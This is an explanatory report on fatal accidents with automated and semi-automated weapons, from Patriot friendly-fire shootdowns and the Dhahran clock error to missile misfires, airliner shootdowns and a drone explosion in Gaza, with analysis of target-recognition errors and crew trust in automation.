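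The first reports placed more of the blame on Kao. An anonymous defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted man had switched the console from simulation to combat mode. The Control Yuan's impeachment document, which draws on a much longer inquiry, instead says that Chen had selected combat mode. A vice admiral said that Kao had hit the launch button by accident, according to Taipei Times (2016). But firing required both a launch key and a confirmation key, so Kao more likely pressed them on purpose, thinking that nothing would fire. Space Daily reported that prosecutors found he had not noticed the console's indication that missiles 3 and 4 were live.

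The console's design made this mistake easier. It had a training mode, but it also accepted simulated targets in combat mode, with live missiles connected. A live missile fired at a simulated target would fly to the coordinates entered for it. After a restart, the console returned to its previous mode. The navy had also issued no drill manual for the missile, although it had begun fitting the missile to this class of ship almost six years earlier. After the accident, the navy promised to redesign the system to prevent accidental launches, Taipei Times reported.

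The simulated target was about 74 kilometres to the northwest. The missile reached the area in about two minutes and went through a fishing boat, the *Hsiang Li Sheng*, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring the three other people on board. The War Zone infers that the missile's radar must have detected the boat and treated it like a warship. This is almost certainly right, because a missile without a working seeker would have been very unlikely to hit a small boat in open sea. Defense News's source was surprised that the seeker had found a carbon-fibre boat with such a low radar cross-section, but there was no warship at the simulated position to return a stronger echo.

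The warhead did not explode. The ministry said the boat was too light and weak to set off a fuse designed for warships, according to *MND denies conspiracy theories regarding Navy missile fiasco*. The published findings describe no malfunction in the missile, and the faulty display had already been replaced. The crew's errors caused the launch of a live missile, and its seeker then worked as designed.

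### The Konarak

On 10 May 2020, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* launched a Noor anti-ship missile at a practice target that another Iranian ship, the support vessel *Konarak*, had put in the water. The *Konarak* was near the target, and by the official account the missile hit it instead. The accident killed 19 sailors and injured 15.

The missile that struck the *Konarak* locked on to the ship rather than the target, according to Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020). State television blamed the ship for "not creating enough distance between itself and the target", as quoted in The War Zone's *Here’s All That’s Left Of Iranian Navy Ship Struck By Missile*. Dahlgren's *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (2020) also says the ship had stayed too close to the testing area.

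On this account, the seeker could have hit the wrong object without malfunctioning. The *Konarak* was 47 metres long and probably returned a stronger echo than a floating target, although navies often put reflectors on practice targets to make them look bigger. If both were in the search area and the software chose the strongest echo, it would have selected the ship. However, neither the Noor's selection rule nor the distance between the ship and the target is public.

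Defense Mirror's *Iranian Vessel Exploded Due to Failed Mine-laying, Not Hit by Missile* (2020) relays reports that the *Jamaran* fired too early, which would make the frigate's crew responsible rather than the support ship's. It also cites a website linked to the Iranian army, which suggested that the homing device had malfunctioned or that an enemy had interfered with it. The website apparently offered no evidence of interference, and blaming an enemy would have been convenient for the navy.

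The Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Jarida quoted an unnamed Iranian official who said that no missile had struck the ship and that one of its own mines had exploded during a secret test. This is less likely, because photographs show that the blast and fire destroyed the upper part of the ship but left the hull afloat. A mine in the water would normally damage the hull most. Iranian state media were also unreliable about basic facts. One report said that the ship had sunk, according to DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020), but the navy had towed it to port. Iran does not appear to have published a technical investigation, so the official explanation is plausible but unproven.

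### When a trained program does the recognising

Radar seekers like these cannot tell a warship from a fishing boat by appearance. Camera-based recognition is supposed to fix this. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traced automatic target recognition back to the 1970s and found that its performance fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. It described machine learning in weapons as still experimental. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, and small drones can carry it.

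A program that learns to recognise targets depends on the pictures used to train it. If most of the tanks in them stand in green fields, the program may rely partly on the green background and do badly in snow. Crews in Ukraine weld cages on to their tanks and cover them with nets, so a tank there may look very different from those in older pictures. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argued that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and test a system. More data can help, but an enemy can then change how its vehicles look.

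A person who sees an unfamiliar machine can say so. Many recognisers can't, because they have to divide 100% among the categories they know. Suppose a program knows only tanks, lorries and cars. It gives each picture a score *z* for each category and usually turns the scores into percentages with the formula

p(tank) = e^z(tank) / (e^z(tank) + e^z(lorry) + e^z(car))

Suppose the program is given an image of a combine harvester, which has a large body and a long pipe that looks a little like a gun. If the scores are 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for car, the formula gives about 98% for tank. This means only that the harvester matches the program's pattern for a tank much better than its patterns for a lorry or a car, not that 98 out of 100 such objects are tanks.

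Confidence can even rise as pictures become stranger. If an unusual scene doubled all three scores, the figure for tank would rise to 99.96%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network can give nearly 100% confidence for inputs far from its training data. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar pictures, or a category for "none of these", but these safeguards can also fail on a scene nobody thought of.

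In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that failed in this way. Its developers had trained it to find a single missile seen at an angle by one sensor. Testers then gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly above by a different sensor. It was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly recognised tanks 84% of the time, while the US military's Maven system managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models are probably much better, but these tests show that a change in sensor, viewing angle or weather can make recognition much less accurate.

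Most of the published figures from Ukraine, where both sides use this technology in large numbers, don't measure how often weapons pick the wrong target. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In many of these drones, a pilot marks the target on a screen and the software follows it for the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The figures therefore mainly show that the software can follow a target someone has chosen, not how often it would mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle if it had to choose by itself.

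In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published how often its target-recognition software selects the wrong object. Outsiders can't easily work this out from the wreckage either. Russian pilots have also used drones to attack civilians deliberately, so a burned-out bus might be the result of a software error, a pilot's mistake or a deliberate attack.

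### Why rare targets produce many false ones

A recogniser can have impressive test scores and still be wrong about half of the objects it flags. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are hostile. The recogniser finds 95% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It will flag on average

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 hostile vehicles

0.01 × 990 = 9.9 harmless vehicles

More than half of the flagged vehicles are harmless, because there are 99 times as many harmless vehicles that the program could wrongly flag. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the same program would flag 475 of them and only 5 harmless ones. An army that tested the program on a range full of tanks could therefore overestimate how reliable its flags would be on a road used mostly by farmers.

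For harmless vehicles to make up just 5% of those flagged on the original road, the program could flag only about one harmless vehicle in 2,000. Showing that it meets this standard takes a great deal of testing.

Loitering can make the problem worse, because a munition that circles for half an hour may examine the same lorry many times. If each look had an independent 1% chance of a false match, and one match were enough to trigger an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack after 100 looks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower, because looks are not independent: a lorry that resembles a launcher in one frame will usually resemble it in the next. Requiring several matches in a row would help against brief glitches, but not against a lorry that looks like a launcher from every angle.

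### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a weapon of this kind has attacked people by itself is about Libya. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier between forces allied to the government in Tripoli and forces led by Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small, multi-rotor Turkish loitering munition. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

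The panel did not establish that a drone had killed people without orders for the first time, although some news reports took this to mean that. Its report describes what the weapons could do, but does not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or any particular death caused by one. Wreckage can show that a munition was present, but seldom whether a person was steering it. The manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator has to choose the target. That may be how the company intends customers to use the weapon, but it does not show what happened in Libya.

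Even if a Kargu-2 did kill retreating soldiers by itself, its users wanted to attack those soldiers. The deaths would matter to the debate over autonomous weapons, but they would not be accidents in the sense used here.

No public investigation appears to have firmly attributed a death to a learned recogniser's error, but this is only weak evidence that no such death has occurred. To show that such an error caused a death, investigators would need the picture the program received, the category it assigned and proof that no person had chosen the target. A loitering munition usually destroys its computer when it strikes, so those records are lost unless it has already transmitted them.

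## Why have automated air defences killed friendly crews and civilians?

An air defence system often has about a minute to establish whether something in the sky is an enemy before it fires. A Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, travels roughly 100 kilometres in that time. Nobody can plot its course by hand that quickly, so computers do most of the tracking and crews act on what their screens show. Some people have died because the screens showed false information, and others because crews misread accurate information.

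### From radar echo to launch

The radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. A single echo is only a dot, so the computer links successive dots into a track and works out the object's speed, heading and rate of climb or descent. To find the next dot, it calculates

next position = last position + velocity × time since the last echo

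and, like a missile's seeker, ignores echoes from outside a gate around that point, called the range gate.

The computer then compares the track with stored rules and assigns it a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. Patriot's rules use speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A ballistic missile is fairly easy to recognise because it comes down steeply and much faster than a jet. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, is harder to recognise because it descends fast towards the radar, as does a fighter returning to an airfield near the battery.

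IFF is supposed to tell the two apart, since a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer the battery's query. The query has several modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. IFF can positively identify only friends. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder will answer.

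Finally, the system either recommends a launch or carries one out. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, calls Patriot's two modes semi-automatic and automatic. Automatic is the supervised mode, in which the battery fires by itself unless stopped. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

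Each step relies on the result of the one before, so an early error can pass through all of them. If interference creates a track where there is no object, the computer may classify it as a missile. The IFF query will then seem to confirm this, because there is nothing there to reply.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, days into the American-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado bomber returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It instantly killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. Their aircraft was the second of two returning to the base, and had just begun to descend when the missile hit it at 17,938 feet.

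The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, received no reply and launched. The RAF Board of Inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its crew.

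One factor was the classification rule. It was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and was so broad that a Tornado descending to land fit its criteria. The board thought the rule should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. This seems right, particularly as aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles and Iraq's combat jets stayed on the ground throughout the invasion. The computer applied the rule correctly, so this was a fault in the specification and not a malfunction.

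The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting would have endangered the radar and the people around it.

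The battery also had no direct link to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown a friendly aircraft returning to base. When the ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the battery lacked direct links to headquarters, not that it chose its own targets.

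IFF failed on both the battery and the Tornado. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of the poor communications. The Tornado's transponder had passed its Mode 4 check on the ground, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the same failure had disabled the warning light. The board called the missing Mode 1 codes a contributory factor, but if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, loading them would not have helped.

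There were procedures for an aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew could not use them without knowing that theirs was broken. Main was also flying at the height and speed the published procedures required. Those procedures might have routed the Tornado differently if the planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries.

It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that Patriots were in automatic mode at the time. But the ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, and discusses what would have happened if they had "delayed firing", which suggests that a person ordered the launch. The ministry's version deserves more weight because the board had witness statements from British and American personnel. If the ministry is right, the battery was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the crew accepted the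 computer's mistaken classification.

The American inquiry put more emphasis on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch. But the transponder was a poor safeguard, because one hidden electrical fault could disable it.

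Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to Paul Scharre, whom the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites. In *Machine Failing*, Ding reports that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators' training.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. According to Hawley, crews kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This let people prevent a launch, provided they remembered that a launcher returned to ready could fire automatically.

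On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the launchers prepared but not fired, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

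The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it. Near the predicted point of impact, it switched on its own seeker, which found White's jet rather than a ballistic missile. White died, and the family later sued the manufacturer.

Central Command's published summary gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The command centre then ordered two launches. The summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

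The two accounts may be partly compatible. Ding writes that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, known as ghost tracks. If that happened here, there was no missile, but the jet helped to create the track. That would also explain why the jet was near the interceptor's path, which Hawley suggests was a coincidence.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the tactical director ordered the launch. Hawley says the director's words amounted to an order to fire but weren't meant as one, and a short official summary could easily have described them as a launch order. Hawley's version is more specific and explains more. He also led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews and spoke with members of the investigating team, though *Patriot Wars* appeared 14 years after the accident.

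According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Agreement between two radars is convincing only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each had an independent 1% chance of showing a false missile, both would do so once in 10,000 times. But if the radars were interfering with each other, one fault could produce both reports, and the second would add little evidence that the missile was real.

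Some crews already knew about false tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, described operators seeing false ballistic missile tracks and wondering whether they were real, in an account also held by the AI Incident Database. Riggs was there when an American F-16 fired on the battery two days after the Tornado's loss, hurting nobody. The pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting the jet and assumed the radar was Iraqi.

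### What the Patriot reviews found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the invasion. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile. With up to 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

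On the same numbers, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If transponders failed on just 1% of sorties, there would be 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine missiles. Many of those flights would never come near a battery or resemble a missile, but treating silence as a sign of hostility was still dangerous with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. The United States and its NATO allies have since moved to Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. Mode 5 also works only if the aircraft's transponder has power, so the Tornado could still have failed to identify itself.

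The board's second criticism was that Patriots, warships and radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected. A battery could be "very much alone", even when its equipment had arrived. The board also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not an invasion with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

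Hawley traces the mismatch to the 1970s. An engineer for the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war, missing a warhead was far worse than firing at the wrong target. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and friendly jets. When it entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using automatic mode.

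The Army switched Patriot to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic mode was too slow against Scuds. Hawley says that the Army came home overconfident in automatic mode, then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. He had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. The work on the 2003 accidents criticised crews for "naïve" trust in the system and their training for teaching drills instead of judgement. Patriot also gave operators few chances to influence an automatic engagement. Hawley argues that an inadequately trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

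Hawley has an interest in showing that the 1992 warning was right, but the Defense Science Board and the RAF inquiry also criticised the training and the trust in automation.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software. By the time soldiers could test it, the contractor, Raytheon, had largely finished the design, and major changes had become too expensive. Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. This doubt is more convincing for the F/A-18, where better software could have required a separate order to fire, than for the Tornado, where the RAF board thought a short delay would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

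More human control can also make air defences too slow to stop missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They succeeded against eight and probably the ninth, and none of the nine killed coalition troops. Hawley accepts that automatic mode is necessary when many missiles arrive at once. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this was often too slow for ballistic missiles and in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

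### The clock at Dhahran

In Patriot's deadliest known software failure, the system did not fire at a Scud that hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The Scud killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. This report does not count these deaths as accidental, because Iraq fired the missile deliberately, but they show that people can also die when a defensive system fails to recognise a real threat.

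The cause was a rounding error. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, which computers use, one tenth is

0.000110011001100...

and the pattern never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits (binary digits), so it cut off the rest. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the total error was

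3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

That matters because a Scud travels more than 1.5 kilometres in a second. The range gate's position depended on time, so an error in time moved the gate away from the missile. The GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives these figures:

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
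|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. The radar searched the wrong place, and the battery never launched. The shifts in metres imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour the GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift would have been about 575 metres, still far too much for Patriot to track the missile.

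The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others. This incomplete correction made the original fault much more dangerous. Predicting the next position requires only the time between two echoes, so if both times had the same error, subtracting one from the other would have removed it. Instead, the computer was subtracting a time with one error from a time with another.

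The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack. Israeli forces also operated Patriots and had recorded their systems' performance. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had not used their own data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours or more. Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia it was used to defend fixed sites.

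The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long was too long. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the soldiers. The physicist Theodore Postol, who studied videos of the engagements, told Congress in 1992 that Patriots had missed Scuds at a high rate.

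### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate much of the work from tracking a target to firing, but in this case the crew made the decision to fire. They believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the aircraft was an airliner and was climbing.

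Ding's account draws on the Navy's official investigation, which found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including that the aircraft was climbing. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. In two other explanations, the way Aegis presented its data contributed to the mistake.

The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Someone may also have misread the aircraft's falling range as its altitude. A rate-of-change indicator would have made a miscalculation or a misreading less likely. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis in the 1970s, recalled fighting unsuccessfully for one, although the account of that dispute is his own.

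The other explanation is that Aegis reused the airliner's label for another aircraft. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides*, an American ship nearby, had labelled it 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the system automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked for the altitude of 4474 would therefore have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. The system did not alert the crew to the change.

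The reconstruction would explain why several people reported a descent, but it is not proven. If it is right, the design partly caused the crew's mistake, because a reused label was bound to confuse someone eventually.

IFF added to the confusion. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator on the *Vincennes* reported a military one. The Navy's investigators thought the operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport the airliner had departed from, so the military code was probably a genuine reply from an aircraft on the ground there.

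### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had not closed its airspace. The unit was using a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system.

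Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved the Tor and then failed to align it with north. A radar measures an object's direction relative to its own vehicle, so the computer needs the vehicle's heading to place the object on a map. The heading was wrong by more than 100 degrees, which rotated every track around the vehicle by the same amount. The error didn't affect distance, speed or altitude, but it made an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appear to be approaching the city from the southwest.

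By this account, the operator tried to report the target to the command centre, could not get through, and fired two missiles without the required permission. The system correctly processed a wrong heading that people had given it, and the operator mistook its output for an incoming attack. Comparing a few tracks with scheduled flights might have revealed the misalignment. The system could also have warned the crew that its heading did not match a compass.

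Iran held most of the evidence for this explanation, and had denied for three days that a missile was involved. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that Iran's account left major questions unanswered, but found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. An Ontario court ruled the same year that the shooting was probably deliberate. The team's conclusion is more persuasive because it rested on a technical and intelligence review, while the court heard only one side because Iran did not contest the case. An accident is therefore more likely, though outsiders have not been able to verify the misalignment.

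### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement, attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery or a fighter.

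By 3 March, people familiar with the shooting down of US F-15s in Kuwait suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered a surface-to-air missile the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. It had been natural to suspect a Patriot, because Kuwait owns them and Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discussed the training that comes with Patriot missiles, although neither government had yet explained what happened.

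Three people familiar with the initial findings told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) again attributed the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire, and the news site Elbalad, relaying the report, specified a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

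The fighter explanation is the best supported, but it depends on unnamed sources, and Central Command does not appear to have published a final report. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The Kuwaiti pilot's missiles probably had automatic seekers, but there is no public evidence that a seeker or a computer selected the Americans as targets. On present evidence, the incident should not count as a failure of automated air defence.

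## How do drones, robots and automatic guns kill or injure their own crews?

Some automated weapons kill their operators without selecting a target. Someone has to carry a drone to its launch point, clear a jammed gun or tow a robot boat home, and the machine may be loaded or powered at the time. If it moves, fires or explodes before they get away from it, it can kill or injure them.

### When the radio link fails

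A pilot steers a small armed drone by radio, and distance, hills or jamming can break the connection. Its makers or crew therefore have to choose before take-off what the drone will do if that happens. It can hover until the signal comes back, land on the spot, cut its motors and fall, continue along a planned route, or fly back to where it started, which drone makers call return-to-home.

None of these responses is safe everywhere. A drone that cuts its motors cannot fly away, but it falls on whatever is below. Hovering only delays the problem until the battery runs low. Return-to-home makes sense for an expensive camera drone, but an explosive drone would bring its warhead back to the crew.

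For return-to-home, the autopilot usually stores the drone's satellite position at take-off. If no radio signal arrives for a set number of seconds, the drone climbs to a set height, flies in a straight line to the stored position and descends. If the crew has moved on, the drone may come down on someone else. If the set height is 30 metres, the drone may hit a 40-metre mast in its path. Jamming can also block the satellite signal, so that the autopilot cannot navigate back accurately, and spoofing can send the drone to the wrong place.

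The time an autopilot waits before treating the link as lost also matters. The type of drone that exploded in Gaza in September 2026 can reach 130 kilometres per hour, or about 36 metres per second, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). At that speed, a drone would travel more than 100 metres with nobody steering it during a three-second wait. With a much shorter wait, every brief interruption would set off the lost-link response.

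A drone's automatic response to losing its control link sometimes fails. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

Drones can also crash when the link to the pilot is working. Army posts are full of cables, antennas and nets, and a drone that has just taken off is too low for its pilot to recover from a mistake. Many cheap first-person-view drones have no obstacle sensors. If the drone is armed, the danger after a crash depends mainly on its fuze.

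### How a fuze is meant to stay safe

A fuze sets off a warhead and must also prevent it from exploding too early. The main charge in a modern warhead is fairly insensitive, so a knock will not normally set it off. The detonator, a much smaller and more sensitive charge, starts the explosion. In a typical mechanical fuze, a solid barrier separates the two charges until launch, or the detonator sits out of line with the main charge. If the detonator goes off by accident, the main charge should stay intact. Arming the fuze means removing the barrier or bringing the parts into line.

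The fuze should arm only after a real launch, which it detects from physical effects that rarely occur together in storage or handling. An artillery shell, for instance, accelerates violently in the barrel and spins very fast. Dropping the shell may produce a similar jolt but not the spin, so a fuze that requires both stays unarmed. Many fuzes also arm only once the munition is some distance from the crew.

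The American military standard for fuze design requires at least two independent safety features and allows no more than one safety failure in a million before arming begins. Two features that each fail once in 1,000 times meet that limit only if their failures are independent. If one damaged circuit could release both, the warhead's safety would depend on that circuit alone.

Safe arming is harder on small drones because they take off gently and do not spin like shells. Their fuzes may have to rely on the time since take-off, the drone's height or a radio command from the pilot. A drone that hits a pole seconds after take-off may already have met some of the conditions for arming.

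Many fuzes cannot return to a safe state once armed. A munition that was launched but failed to explode can therefore be more dangerous than one still in its box, and a soldier usually can't tell from the outside whether it is armed. Bomb disposal teams often destroy such munitions where they lie.

### The drone in Gaza

The two reservists who died in Gaza on 24 September 2026, Nadav Kali, 24, and Ofek Moalem, 23, were flying drones called Atalef from a post near Beit Hanoun. An Atalef carries about two kilograms of explosive and destroys itself when it attacks its target, according to the news site Walla (2026). Their first drone reached its target, and the second crashed.

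The army's preliminary inquiry found that the drone crashed during take-off, according to The Times of Israel. JNS first reported that it had turned back towards the troops. If it did, the cause could have been jamming, a technical fault or, if the drone had such a function, an automatic return after a lost link.

On 27 September, Israel National News gave a more detailed account, citing the army's radio station. It reported an assessment that the drone had hit something, possibly an electric cable or a pole, as it took off. Kali and Moalem heard a noise and lost the picture from the drone's camera. They switched off the remote control, which was supposed to prevent the charge from exploding. The drone had fallen onto a canopy inside the post, close to other soldiers, so the two men decided to carry it outside, and it exploded on the way.

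The later account is more credible because it agrees with the preliminary inquiry about the take-off and explains how the men learned of the crash. It also makes jamming unnecessary as an explanation, and the army increasingly believed that Hamas had played no part. However, Israel National News' *Two IDF soldiers wounded in Lebanon after playing with live ammunition* (2026), published on 9 October, still said the drone had turned back, as in the earlier version. That article was mainly about another accident and gave no new evidence, so it may have repeated the first reports.

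Hitting a cable would explain the crash but not the explosion several minutes later. Switching off a remote control stops the operator from sending a command to detonate, but it doesn't necessarily make an armed fuze safe. The crash could have damaged a switch or a wire that then made contact when the men lifted the drone. The Atalef's fuze design is not public, so this is only one possibility. The army was still examining why the safety mechanism had not worked and does not appear to have published an answer since.

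The army already had reason to treat fallen Atalefs as dangerous. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cited a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12 that drones of this type had failed to detonate at least seven times, and that in three more incidents, all in 2025, they had exploded while soldiers were examining them. These figures do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many Atalefs the army has flown or how many fallen ones soldiers have handled safely.

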